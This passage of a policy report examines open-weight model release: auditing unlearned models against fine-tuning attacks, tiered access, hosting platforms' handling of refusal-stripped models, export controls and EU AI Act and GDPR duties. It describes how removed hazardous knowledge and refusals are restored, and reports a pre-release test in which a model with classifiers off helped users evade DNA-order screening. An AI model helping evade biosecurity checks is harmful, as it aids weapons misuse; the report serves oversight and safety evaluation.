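One reply is to assess added risk but also set a fixed ceiling on absolute risk. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering both, because a series of releases could gradually reach a high level of risk. OpenAI did this by requiring gpt-oss to stay below its High threshold. That threshold also needs a fixed reference point, because it depends on how much a model helps novices beyond what is otherwise available. If the comparison always includes the newest open models, the ceiling can rise with them.

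Another reply is that defences improve, so a capability that would be dangerous today may be less dangerous after companies have fixed their software. Thinking Machines relies on this idea in its plans for staged access, but says it has not decided how to measure society's readiness. The argument is also weaker for biology, where vulnerabilities can't be fixed with a software update.

A developer might also reply that withholding its model would achieve little because others would release similar ones anyway. That may justify one company's decision, but it is a poor rule for a government, which can influence many companies at once. A government could compare each release with the models available on a fixed date, as well as with the newest models, to measure the total increase since that date.

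### What an unlearned model would have to show

Under the added-risk standard, unlearning deserves credit only for the difference it makes after an attack. If A is a model's score on hazardous questions after the strongest attack the evaluator tried, then

credit for unlearning = A(original) − A(unlearned)

added capability = A(unlearned) − best existing open model

The scores below are invented. The best existing open model scores 60 after the same attack.

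| Version | Asked directly | After the attack | Above the best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74 | 75 | 15 |
| Unlearned, knowledge suppressed | 30 | 72 | 12 |
| Unlearned, knowledge mostly removed | 30 | 61 | 1 |

The unlearned versions look identical on direct questions. After the attack, suppression gets 3 points of credit and removal gets 14. With a tolerance of 3 points, only the last version would pass.

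If the original model had scored 58 after the attack, it would have passed without any unlearning. Unlearning therefore affects the decision only when a model would otherwise be ahead of existing open models. In those cases, developers have the strongest reason to rely on unlearning, and a mistaken audit would do the most harm.

Neither company's attack would be enough to test an unlearned model. Thinking Machines only trained its models to comply, not to recover missing knowledge. OpenAI's attack was broader but did not add the filtered documents back. An evaluator would need to try that and also run Deeb and Roger's audit repeatedly.

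The evaluator should also test the model with access to a web browser, because most of fine-tuned gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser. Like the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, an unlearned model may do well once it can look up the information it lost.

The credit a removal deserves also depends on the attacker's budget. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest filtered protein model for at most 79 dollars of computation, while OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars. Against that attacker, a removal that costs 79 dollars to reverse earns almost no credit. It may still stop someone who lacks suitable data or doesn't know how to fine-tune a model. A developer should therefore report the score after attacks of several sizes.

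## Tiered release and the points where access controls still work

A developer that has tested how its model scores after an attack still has to decide who may use it. It can publish the weights, keep them private, give copies to vetted researchers, or let people use the model on its own servers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes choosing among these options by tiered release, in which the developer widens access only as the evidence for the model's safety allows.

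### The proposed tiers and who would set them

Özcan and colleagues do not number their tiers, but they describe four outcomes.

| Outcome | When it applies | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Most models, if a credible assessment finds the risk low | Nothing, once people have copies |
| Verified downloads | Models above a danger threshold that offer clear scientific benefits | Who receives a copy, and on what terms |
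| Sandbox | Research that does not require the weights themselves | The weights, the logs and every account |
| No release | Models that no tier could make safe | Everything |

The verified downloads would follow the example of dbGaP, a US archive of genetic data, and UK Biobank, which holds health data from volunteers. Both check researchers' credentials and require them to protect what they receive. In a later article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel acknowledge that applying this approach to AI models would take careful new design.

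The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each of n recipients has a probability p of leaking the weights in a year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 recipients and 87% with 200. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks built into the weights, some of which can identify a single copy. Such a watermark might show whose copy leaked, and so encourage recipients to be careful, but it cannot undo a leak.

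The proposal calls for tests against specific threats but sets no pass marks. It recommends a safety case, a document in which a developer makes a precise claim, presents evidence and explains why the evidence supports the claim. For an unlearned model, the claim should probably differ by tier. Before open release, a developer might have to show that no attack costing less than $100,000 makes the model more useful for hazardous biology than the best existing open model. For verified downloads, the security of the recipients' computers matters more, because the developer relies on that security as well as on the unlearning. For a sandbox, the main question is whether anyone could copy the weights out.

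Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Intelligence and biosecurity agencies could contribute classified evidence. International standards bodies would be the natural choice to set such rules, but they work too slowly.

These institutions may not agree. When the report came out in July 2025, Britain's institute focused on the most advanced models and Singapore's on particular applications, while the future of the American institute was uncertain. Experts can also reach different conclusions because they study different things. The US National Academies examined specialised biological design tools, while RAND, a research institute, examined general language models. Both found that creating a biological weapon still required considerable expertise, but RAND treated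 the problem as much more urgent.

For now, each developer decides how to release its own models, even if other developers are more cautious. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risks, so the scores don't show that R1 was equally dangerous, but there was no common test to determine whether it was.

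Licences are a poor substitute for tiered release. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its Llama models, but Chinese researchers allegedly used one for military work.

### What a developer can control before publication

A developer that unlearns a model still has the original weights and the forget data. Anyone who steals the original weights has no need to attack the unlearned version, and the forget data is ideal for restoring the removed knowledge. Both need protection for as long as that knowledge would be dangerous.

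Some of that protection has to work against employees. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists separation of duties, approval steps, audit logs and careful management of encryption keys as defences against insiders. The engineer who runs the unlearning should not be able to copy the original model without a colleague's approval, and neither should be able to erase the record.

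Secrecy about the forget data makes outside checking harder. Özcan and colleagues note that publishing training data helps scientists reproduce a model but also makes retraining it for misuse easier. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to publish only a description of the forget data and let auditors examine the data itself, along with the model before and after unlearning, in a sandbox. The auditors should also record a digital fingerprint of the model file they tested, so anyone can later check that the developer published the same file.

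After the audit, the developer can try the model out with customers while keeping the weights. Thinking Machines divides this period into several kinds of access:

- Organisations that defend computer systems use the model early, to find and fix weaknesses.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune it on the company's servers to build protective tools.
- Vetted safety researchers get white-box access.
- The public uses it under monitoring.

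Anthropic used the first of these stages when it gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Hosted fine-tuning lets customers choose their own data and training methods. This allows more misuse than an ordinary API, but the provider can still monitor customers and cut them off. Thinking Machines argues for this stage on safety grounds, but it also has a commercial interest in it because it sells such a service.

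A hosted trial could reveal whether ordinary fine-tuning accidentally restores the removed knowledge. To test this, the provider should interfere as little as possible. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer planning to publish the weights will usually not want to restrict fine-tuning data during the trial, because it needs to see how people would misuse the model without restrictions.

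A trial in which no customer tries to restore the removed knowledge is weak evidence that few downloaders will. If none of 3,000 customers tries, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3 / 3,000, or 0.1%. Among 3 million downloaders, roughly the monthly figure for gpt-oss-120b, 0.1% would be 3,000 people. Even this limit is optimistic because it assumes that the customers resemble later downloaders, when somebody who wants to misuse the model has every reason to wait for the weights.

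Thinking Machines says its stages need not end in open release, but it has not yet said what evidence would justify moving a model to the next stage or would make it stop. Until it publishes these criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed a stage or only spent time in it.

### Splitting, locking and encrypting a model

Casper and colleagues survey three ways for people to run part or all of a model on their own machines while the developer keeps some control. None of them lets users run the full model independently, so none is an open release in the usual sense, but they could serve as intermediate steps.

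In a split deployment, the user's computer runs the model's first layers and sends the resulting activations to the developer's server, which runs the rest. The user can't run the full model without the server, so the developer can shut out anyone who misuses it.

Keeping some of a model's layers on the developer's server makes the model slow, because it produces one token at a time and each token requires another exchange with the server. If an exchange adds 50 milliseconds, a 500-token answer takes 25 seconds longer. Users may also be able to rebuild the missing layers, since they can see what goes in and what comes out and train replacements to do the same. Attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, but researchers do not know how much harder this becomes as the model or the hidden share grows. Most work on splitting models has had other aims, such as fitting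 large models onto phones or keeping users' text private.

Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, which check that they are permitted to run it. Users would need specialised equipment, and smaller developers may be unable to afford the supporting infrastructure. Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking to be useful only in niche applications.

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A developer could use it to publish an encrypted model while keeping the only means of encrypting inputs for it. Users could run the model on their own computers but would have to send each question to the developer for encryption, which the developer could refuse. In practice, existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and Inkling has nearly a trillion.

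### Training one model with removable abilities

Li and colleagues proposed an unlearned version for the public and a complete one for approved users. A developer can also plan for two versions from the start of training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a method for this called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). The developer adds groups of parameters, called modules, to a network and updates them selectively during training, so that each specialises in a sensitive subject such as virology. The developer can then switch off a module to remove the ability it holds, or leave it on for trusted users.

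The standard for comparison was data filtering, with a separate model for each combination of abilities. In tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM with its modules off closely matched the filtered models. It was also much cheaper. If one training run costs C, then offering k combinations of abilities costs about

filtering: k × C

GRAM: C

With the five combinations in the study, GRAM cost a fifth as much.

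A developer could publish the weights without the modules and keep the complete model on its servers. This approach is more promising than unlearning a finished model because the sensitive knowledge should never have spread through the public parameters. But even perfect filtering has limits. Maiwald and colleagues restored a filtered protein model for less than $80. The public version may also match a filtered model's scores without its missing ability being as hard to restore, so an auditor would still need to test it by fine-tuning. If a module leaked, an attacker could use it without fine-tuning the public version.

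*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) objects that withholding parameters undermines the purpose of an open release, and that distributing the withheld parameters securely becomes impractical as models grow and access tiers multiply. It proposes releasing one public set of weights, with a small key that unlocks the private abilities for trusted users.

The small key is convenient, but it may not be safe. A key much smaller than the knowledge it unlocks cannot contain that knowledge, so most of the knowledge must be in the public weights. The design only suppresses it, so security depends on whether an attacker can find the key or fine-tune the model to work without one. A developer could not honestly say such a model has lost the knowledge, and should expect Deeb and Roger's audit to test for it.

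### Hosting platforms after publication

Once the weights are public, hosting platforms can still remove altered copies. This matters because only one person has to restore the missing knowledge, and others can then download the result without knowing how to do it themselves. If the attack costs $79 and 1,000 people download the result, the computation costs about 8 cents per download.

Hugging Face already faces this problem with models whose refusals have been removed. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer, reported in November that the platform had hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026, and that many were still there. The platform's rules prohibit models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code, but a model without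 refusals may not have been designed for any of these purposes.

In early October Hugging Face removed a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. It left up the same creator's other "abliterated" and "unrestricted" models, as well as other people's models advertised for attacks. The company did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it treated these models differently. A model whose virology knowledge has been restored might be even harder to classify, since its creator could offer it to vaccine researchers.

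The number of models makes consistent checking difficult. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed about 3.19 million in late October 2026, and three near the top of its trending list carried labels such as "uncensored". A platform that searches names and descriptions will find only the models whose creators advertise what they have done. Casper and colleagues mention methods that reconstruct a model's ancestry from its weights, which could help a platform find the descendants of a particular unlearned model. The platform would then have to test whether each descendant had regained the removed knowledge, and running such tests on thousands of models is an unsolved problem.

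A takedown still has some value because it makes the next person search elsewhere or strip out the safeguards themselves. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could do the stripping themselves, but that offering the results to everyone is a different matter.

### User roles inside one organisation

A hospital that runs an unlearned model on its own servers can control which of the model's abilities each employee can use, as well as who can log in. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) describes one way to do this for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The operator adds private experts for restricted abilities. For each request, a trusted login system sets a value τ to 1 to allow the private experts or 0 to block them. The software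 treats a missing or invalid value as 0, and nothing a user types can change τ.

The study measures the separation as

Δ = average over questions of [S(allowed) − S(public)]

where S is the score on a question under each setting. The hospital would want Δ to be large on restricted subjects and close to zero on ordinary medicine, so that a nurse without special permission still gets good answers about drug doses.

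The permissions must also cover the tools and documents the model can use. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* requires separate authorisation for tools and document searches. Natanzi and Tang warn that a search system can show people documents they have no right to see even if the model is safe. A search of the hospital's virology papers may give an unlearned model the information its developer removed. The hospital could let infectious disease specialists search those papers, keep a log of every query, and prevent the administrators who assign roles from editing the log.

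User roles and logs work only if the user cannot change the permissions, the weights, the software or the computer that runs them. Anyone who downloads the same model at home, including a hospital employee who wants to avoid the log, controls all four. Roles and logs can make an organisation's own use safe and accountable, but they do not justify publishing a model that would otherwise fail its release tests.

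### The case against restriction

In July 2026 a group of technology companies published an open letter in favour of open weights. The letter had 25 signatories when it was first issued (Nvidia, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026).

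The letter accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Its main argument against prohibition is that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. It also says that closed models can fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open models let more people look for faults, and let customers keep their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. Many signatories would profit from wider use of open models, though that does not make their arguments wrong.

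A serious objection to unlearning cybersecurity knowledge is that it can also hinder defenders. Li and colleagues propose giving approved users hosted access to the complete model, but this does not help an organisation that cannot send its data to an outside server. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Nvidia argues that defenders respond more slowly if they cannot run and adapt advanced AI on their own systems.

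Another argument is that restrictions bind only people who obey them. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives the slogan as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". The supply of foreign models strengthens this argument. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese developers have kept publishing strong models and that Xi Jinping endorsed openness in July, though he also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. An August article in Just Security argues that ending American open-weight development would push users towards Chinese models without slowing China.

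The thousands of stripped models on Hugging Face support part of this argument. Anyone who looks for them can find them despite rules about altered copies, and obeying those rules does not protect a company from criminals who ignore them. But those models exist because developers published the originals. They are therefore much stronger evidence against controls that begin after publication than against controls that apply before it.

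If a new model has a dangerous ability that no open model has, withholding its weights keeps that ability from criminals until an open model catches up or someone steals the weights. *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the usual gap between the best closed and open models at about six months. Software companies can use that time to fix flaws, especially if defenders get early access to the model. The delay helps less in biology, where there is no such quick fix.

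Alexander is neutral on restricting open weights. He expects criminals to cause visible but limited damage first, after which governments will act quickly, so he thinks campaigning for a ban now would waste political support. He acknowledges that bioterrorism could be an exception, because attempts are so rare that AI might improve greatly between one and the next. Waiting for a disaster also means that a ban would stop new releases but leave the model that caused the disaster in circulation.

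Some supporters of open weights also see a need for safeguards. CrowdStrike, a security company, was among the first 25 signatories, but its chief executive, George Kurtz, told Stokel-Walker that stripped models were "certainly problematic". An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should have the same duty as other AI companies to reduce foreseeable risks.

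### Where export controls can act

Governments can also restrict access through export law. In the Lawfare article *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that these controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints.

Access controls are much stronger on a hosted model than on an open-weight one. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide.

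The legal basis for that order is doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacks that power now. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog adds that the order covered the models themselves rather than any particular controlled output.

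Weights fit export law better because they can move from one country to another. The American rule from early 2025 covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations but exempts weights that are already public (WilmerHale, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, 2025). According to Tech Policy Press, the Commerce Department does not currently enforce the rule.

Extending the rule to open models would be difficult. An article in Just Security argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access and do little about domestic misuse.

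The published version of an unlearned model would be exempt, but the complete original could fall under the rule if its training was large enough and its weights had stayed private. That would give legal protection to the version that most needs it. It would also complicate verified downloads, since a developer might need a licence before sending the original to an auditor or a vetted laboratory abroad.

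## What the EU AI Act requires and who does the checking

Export law can limit who receives a model, while the EU's AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), governs what organisations must do before they sell AI or use it for certain sensitive purposes. The Act's general rules cover a hospital or an employer that builds a high-risk system on an unlearned model, although the Act does not mention unlearning. In many such cases, the organisation that builds the system also checks it.

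### One unlearned model and two high-risk systems

Suppose a company publishes an open-weight language model, and a university laboratory uses unlearning to target the model's knowledge of hazardous biology and publishes the result. An EU hospital uses the laboratory's version to build software that recommends treatments, and an employer uses it to build software that ranks job applicants. The Act treats the published weights as a general-purpose AI model and each piece of software as an AI system. The hospital and the employer are "providers" because they developed their systems and put them into service under their own names, and "deployers" because they use them.

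The employer's system is high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists recruitment among the sensitive uses. The hospital's software qualifies through Annex I, a list of product safety laws that includes the law on medical devices. AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, adds that a component that serves only convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health. A program that only rewords appointment letters would probably not be high-risk. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May.

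### What the two providers have to show

Article 10 requires the data used to train, validate and test a system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The hospital cannot check the original training data unless the company shares it. Unlearning methods such as RMU are a form of training, so the laboratory's forget and retain sets arguably fall under Article 10 too, as do any records the hospital uses for fine-tuning. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, interpret Article 10 as a duty about datasets, which means that unlearning cannot remedy a breach. They would like lawmakers or courts to settle the point.

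Article 15 requires a level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that suits the system's purpose, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The laboratory's general exam scores would be poor evidence that the model meets this requirement, because an overall score can stay high even when the model has lost a whole subject. The hospital needs to test the model on the tasks it will do there.

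The same article requires the system to resist outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change how it behaves. This covers attacks on the hospital's own system, so the hospital does not have to show that a stranger with a copy of the weights would fail to restore the unlearned virology knowledge. The high-risk rules address harm from a system's errors and misuse in its intended setting, and provide little protection against people who modify the model elsewhere.

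Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. Logs are especially useful with an unlearned model because they can show harmless questions that the model fails on only when a patient's notes mention a dangerous pathogen.

Under Article 14, the people who supervise the system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions and override it. They can do this only if someone tells them what the laboratory removed. Doctors will easily spot the gibberish that RMU models sometimes produce, but they may miss the errors of a model unlearned with ELM, because such a model imitates a novice.

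The employer must also tell workers' representatives before using a high-risk system on staff, and tell applicants that it uses one to help make decisions about them. Marino and colleagues cite evidence that approximate unlearning can worsen bias, so the employer should compare error rates between groups of applicants before and after unlearning. This comparison may require data on ethnicity or disability, which the GDPR normally restricts. The amended Act allows providers to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.

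### Who assesses the system, and from when

The provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements, before the system is used. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, Article 43 of the Act prescribes internal control, which means the provider does the assessment without outside involvement. The provider verifies its quality management, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation.

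The hospital's software goes through the procedure for medical devices, in which a notified body (an organisation designated by a national authority to assess products) usually examines the device. EU law has special rules for devices that a hospital makes only for its own patients, so this hospital should first establish whether its software needs a notified body. If it doesn't, the software may not be high-risk under Annex I.

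| System | Who checks it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | The employer | 2 December 2027 |
| Emergency triage software that is not a medical device | The hospital | 2 December 2027 |
| Treatment software that needs a notified body under device law | The notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Remote biometric identification | The provider, if it fully applies official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |

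Biometrics is the only category in Annex III that can currently require assessment by an outside body. The Commission may extend this to the other categories, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies. For now, national authorities can inspect systems after they enter use. They will have to decide how often to do so, a problem that Lin and colleagues modelled as a game.

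Notified bodies can demand further tests or run their own, and as a last resort they can demand the trained model. The 2026 amendments let bodies already approved under device law also assess AI if an authority has checked their independence and competence, but these bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Act does not require notified bodies to run a fine-tuning audit, and for treatment software such an audit would usually matter less than tests of the software's medical answers.

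The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 to systems like the employer's and in August 2027 to products like the hospital's. The 2026 amendments postponed both dates, so neither provider has to comply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) stresses that the delay leaves the duties unchanged. Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption could discourage improvements, because an employer that launched its system in 2027 and later switched to an unlearned model might have to meet every requirement for the first time.

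### What the company and the laboratory owe

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language. Its provider has four main duties:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to organisations that build on the model
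- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

A developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two requirements. The other two still apply because publishing the weights reveals little about the training data or copyright compliance.

A model does not qualify for the exemption if its licence permits only research, forbids sharing the model, or requires large companies to buy a separate licence. Developers may verify users' identities, as long as the checks do not discriminate unfairly, and may include narrow restrictions for public safety in the licence. A model released through the verified downloads that Özcan and colleagues propose would probably lose the exemption, because recipients could not share it.

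A model also loses the exemption if it poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has been able to enforce model providers' duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

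Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours. At the speed assumed in the protein study, that is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or a quarter of the Act's systemic-risk threshold.

The laboratory would not normally become the provider of the model it unlearned. The Commission considers someone who modifies a model to be its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. For gpt-oss-120b, a third would be 700,000 processor-hours, or about $2.8 million at $4 an hour. Li and colleagues needed at most 500 batches of text to unlearn their models.

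The same indicator would exempt someone who reversed the unlearning. A third of 10²³ operations is about 3.3 × 10²², and the longest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹, some 2,600 times less. Computation is a reasonable indicator of general changes to a model but a poor one for unlearning, because a modification that takes very little computation can remove or restore a dangerous ability. The Commission could still argue that a restoration requiring so little computation had significantly changed the model's systemic risk. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

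The hospital remains responsible for its system, but these rules leave a gap in the information it receives. The company is exempt from providing documentation, and the laboratory, which is not a provider, has no general duty to describe what it removed.

Article 25 may partly close the gap. It requires suppliers of models and other components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and technical access they will give the system's provider. Open-source suppliers are exempt unless they supply general-purpose models. The 2026 amendments add fines for breaches. The requirement seems hard to apply when thousands of organisations download a model from a public website and its developer doesn't know who they are.

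The hospital's safest course is to choose a version whose publisher will sign such an agreement and describe the forget set. The hospital can also download the company's original model and compare the two versions using its own questions. But if the original is public, unlearning has done little to prevent deliberate misuse.

### Where unlearning could help with compliance

Marino and colleagues identify six ways in which unlearning might help organisations comply with the Act, and find technical obstacles to all of them.

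| Aim | What unlearning might remove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Better accuracy | Mislabelled or outdated examples | Finding those examples |
| Less bias | Examples or patterns that cause bias | Unlearning cannot supply missing data about a group |
| Protection against confidentiality attacks | Records that an attacker could extract | Removing some records can expose similar ones |
| Protection against data poisoning | Examples that an attacker planted | Current methods mostly fail |
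| Less harmful output | Dangerous or discriminatory material | Broad concepts have no clear forget set |
| Copyright compliance | Works that the model might reproduce | Unlearning cannot undo unlawful use in training |

The evidence required depends on the aim. If the hospital uses unlearning to correct outdated treatment advice, it needs to show that the model's answers have improved, but not that the old advice is gone from the weights. It may not need to find every outdated document. In some studies, removing only part of the bad data improved accuracy, although others suggest that partial removal can backfire. If the hospital claims to have protected patients' confidentiality, it needs to test that claim with determined attempts to extract their records.

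Marino and colleagues consider training with differential privacy a better protection against confidentiality attacks. The hospital has only the finished weights, so it cannot use this method on the original training data. Approximate unlearning therefore remains relevant despite its weaknesses.

One new rule partly addresses how well an AI system's safeguards must withstand tampering. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems designed to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems from which people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images "without requiring significant technical modification", if the provider has not taken adequate precautions. The amending regulation lists cleaning the training data as one possible precaution. Developers of open image generators might also use unlearning, but it is unclear whether a few minutes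 of fine-tuning would count as significant technical modification.

### Erasure requests under the GDPR

The GDPR already applies to both systems. Its right to erasure, in Article 17, has exceptions, including for some research and public-interest uses. Bogen and colleagues note that unlearning researchers often assume this right extends to models trained on the data, but that lawyers are still debating this. They consider it extreme to interpret the right as forcing a company to delete a whole model at one person's request, since the model also learned from many other people's data.

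A former patient may ask the hospital to erase their record. If the hospital used the record only for its own fine-tuning, it can return to the weights it downloaded and repeat the fine-tuning without the record. This is exact unlearning for the hospital's own data, and it takes no more compute than the original fine-tuning. The hospital may still have a legal duty to keep the medical record itself.

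Even exact unlearning removes only what the record contributed. If one remaining document shows that the patient attended a Tuesday clinic and another shows that the clinic treats epilepsy, the model may still connect the two. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025), a summary of a July 2025 meeting between technical experts and data protection regulators, calls this "latent information".

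If the record was in the company's original training data, the hospital has no such remedy. The experts at the meeting agreed that developers did not yet routinely use exact or approximate unlearning and mostly relied on filters that block unwanted answers. The hospital would have to install its own filters.

Even a good output filter may not satisfy a deletion request. Bogen and colleagues point out that a person may object to the use of their data in training, whether or not the model reveals it. Retraining a model without a person's record also does not stop it from inferring the same information. A regulator therefore needs to decide whether it is enforcing deletion or preventing disclosure before it chooses a test.

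### What an independent tester needs

An independent auditor did not build the model and does not gain if it passes. The employer's internal check does not meet this standard. A notified body comes closer, but providers pay its fees and can generally choose which one to hire, so it has a commercial reason to keep its clients satisfied.

Independence is also of limited value without access. Providers of models with systemic risk can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators and says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the code does not define appropriate access, and propose three levels:

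- **AL1:** black-box access and basic information about the model.
- **AL2:** grey-box access, which here includes fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data, and more information about training and safeguards.
- **AL3:** white-box access, including the freedom to design training objectives, and comprehensive information.

Deeb and Roger's audit would need at least AL2, because it depends on fine-tuning. Testing an unlearned model against an attacker who can try anything would need AL3. Developers often give outside testers less access than this. Thinking Machines has not said whether the outside group that tested Inkling for hazardous knowledge could fine-tune it. Two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week to test it.

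SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what testers can do with better access. On 26 October, OpenAI gave the nonprofit several versions of this closed model, including one with the separate biological classifiers switched off and one with no biological safeguards at all. SecureBio chose its own methods, and one of its tests measured whether the model would help someone evade the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders.

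With the classifiers off, the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, although earlier models tested the same way had refused all of them. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and continued to help, which could have taught a user methods that also worked on the dangerous one. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October. By 6 November, OpenAI had supplied an updated version that refused every request, and it released the model on 17 November.

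The versions with full safeguards had refused every request, so an evaluator who tested only those would have missed the fault. For an open-weight model, the version without classifiers matters most, and the developer has to find such faults before release.

The update restored refusals, which fine-tuning can usually remove, but left the underlying knowledge in the model. SecureBio also had only 15 weekdays between receiving access and delivering its final report, fewer than the Code of Practice recommends. That was enough time to find a missing safeguard, but an evaluator would probably need longer to try many kinds of fine-tuning on an unlearned model.

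The United States is relying on voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before those standards exist.

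The commitment goes further than the Act does for the employer, who doesn't need an outside auditor. But it is voluntary, and a company that breaks it does not face the Act's fines. An audit of internal controls can show whether a company followed its procedures, which helps to check a claim that it deleted data. To check a claim that it removed dangerous knowledge from a model, the auditor also needs to attack the weights to try to recover that knowledge. The six companies do not include the developers of the recent open-weight models Inkling, Ergo, Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.
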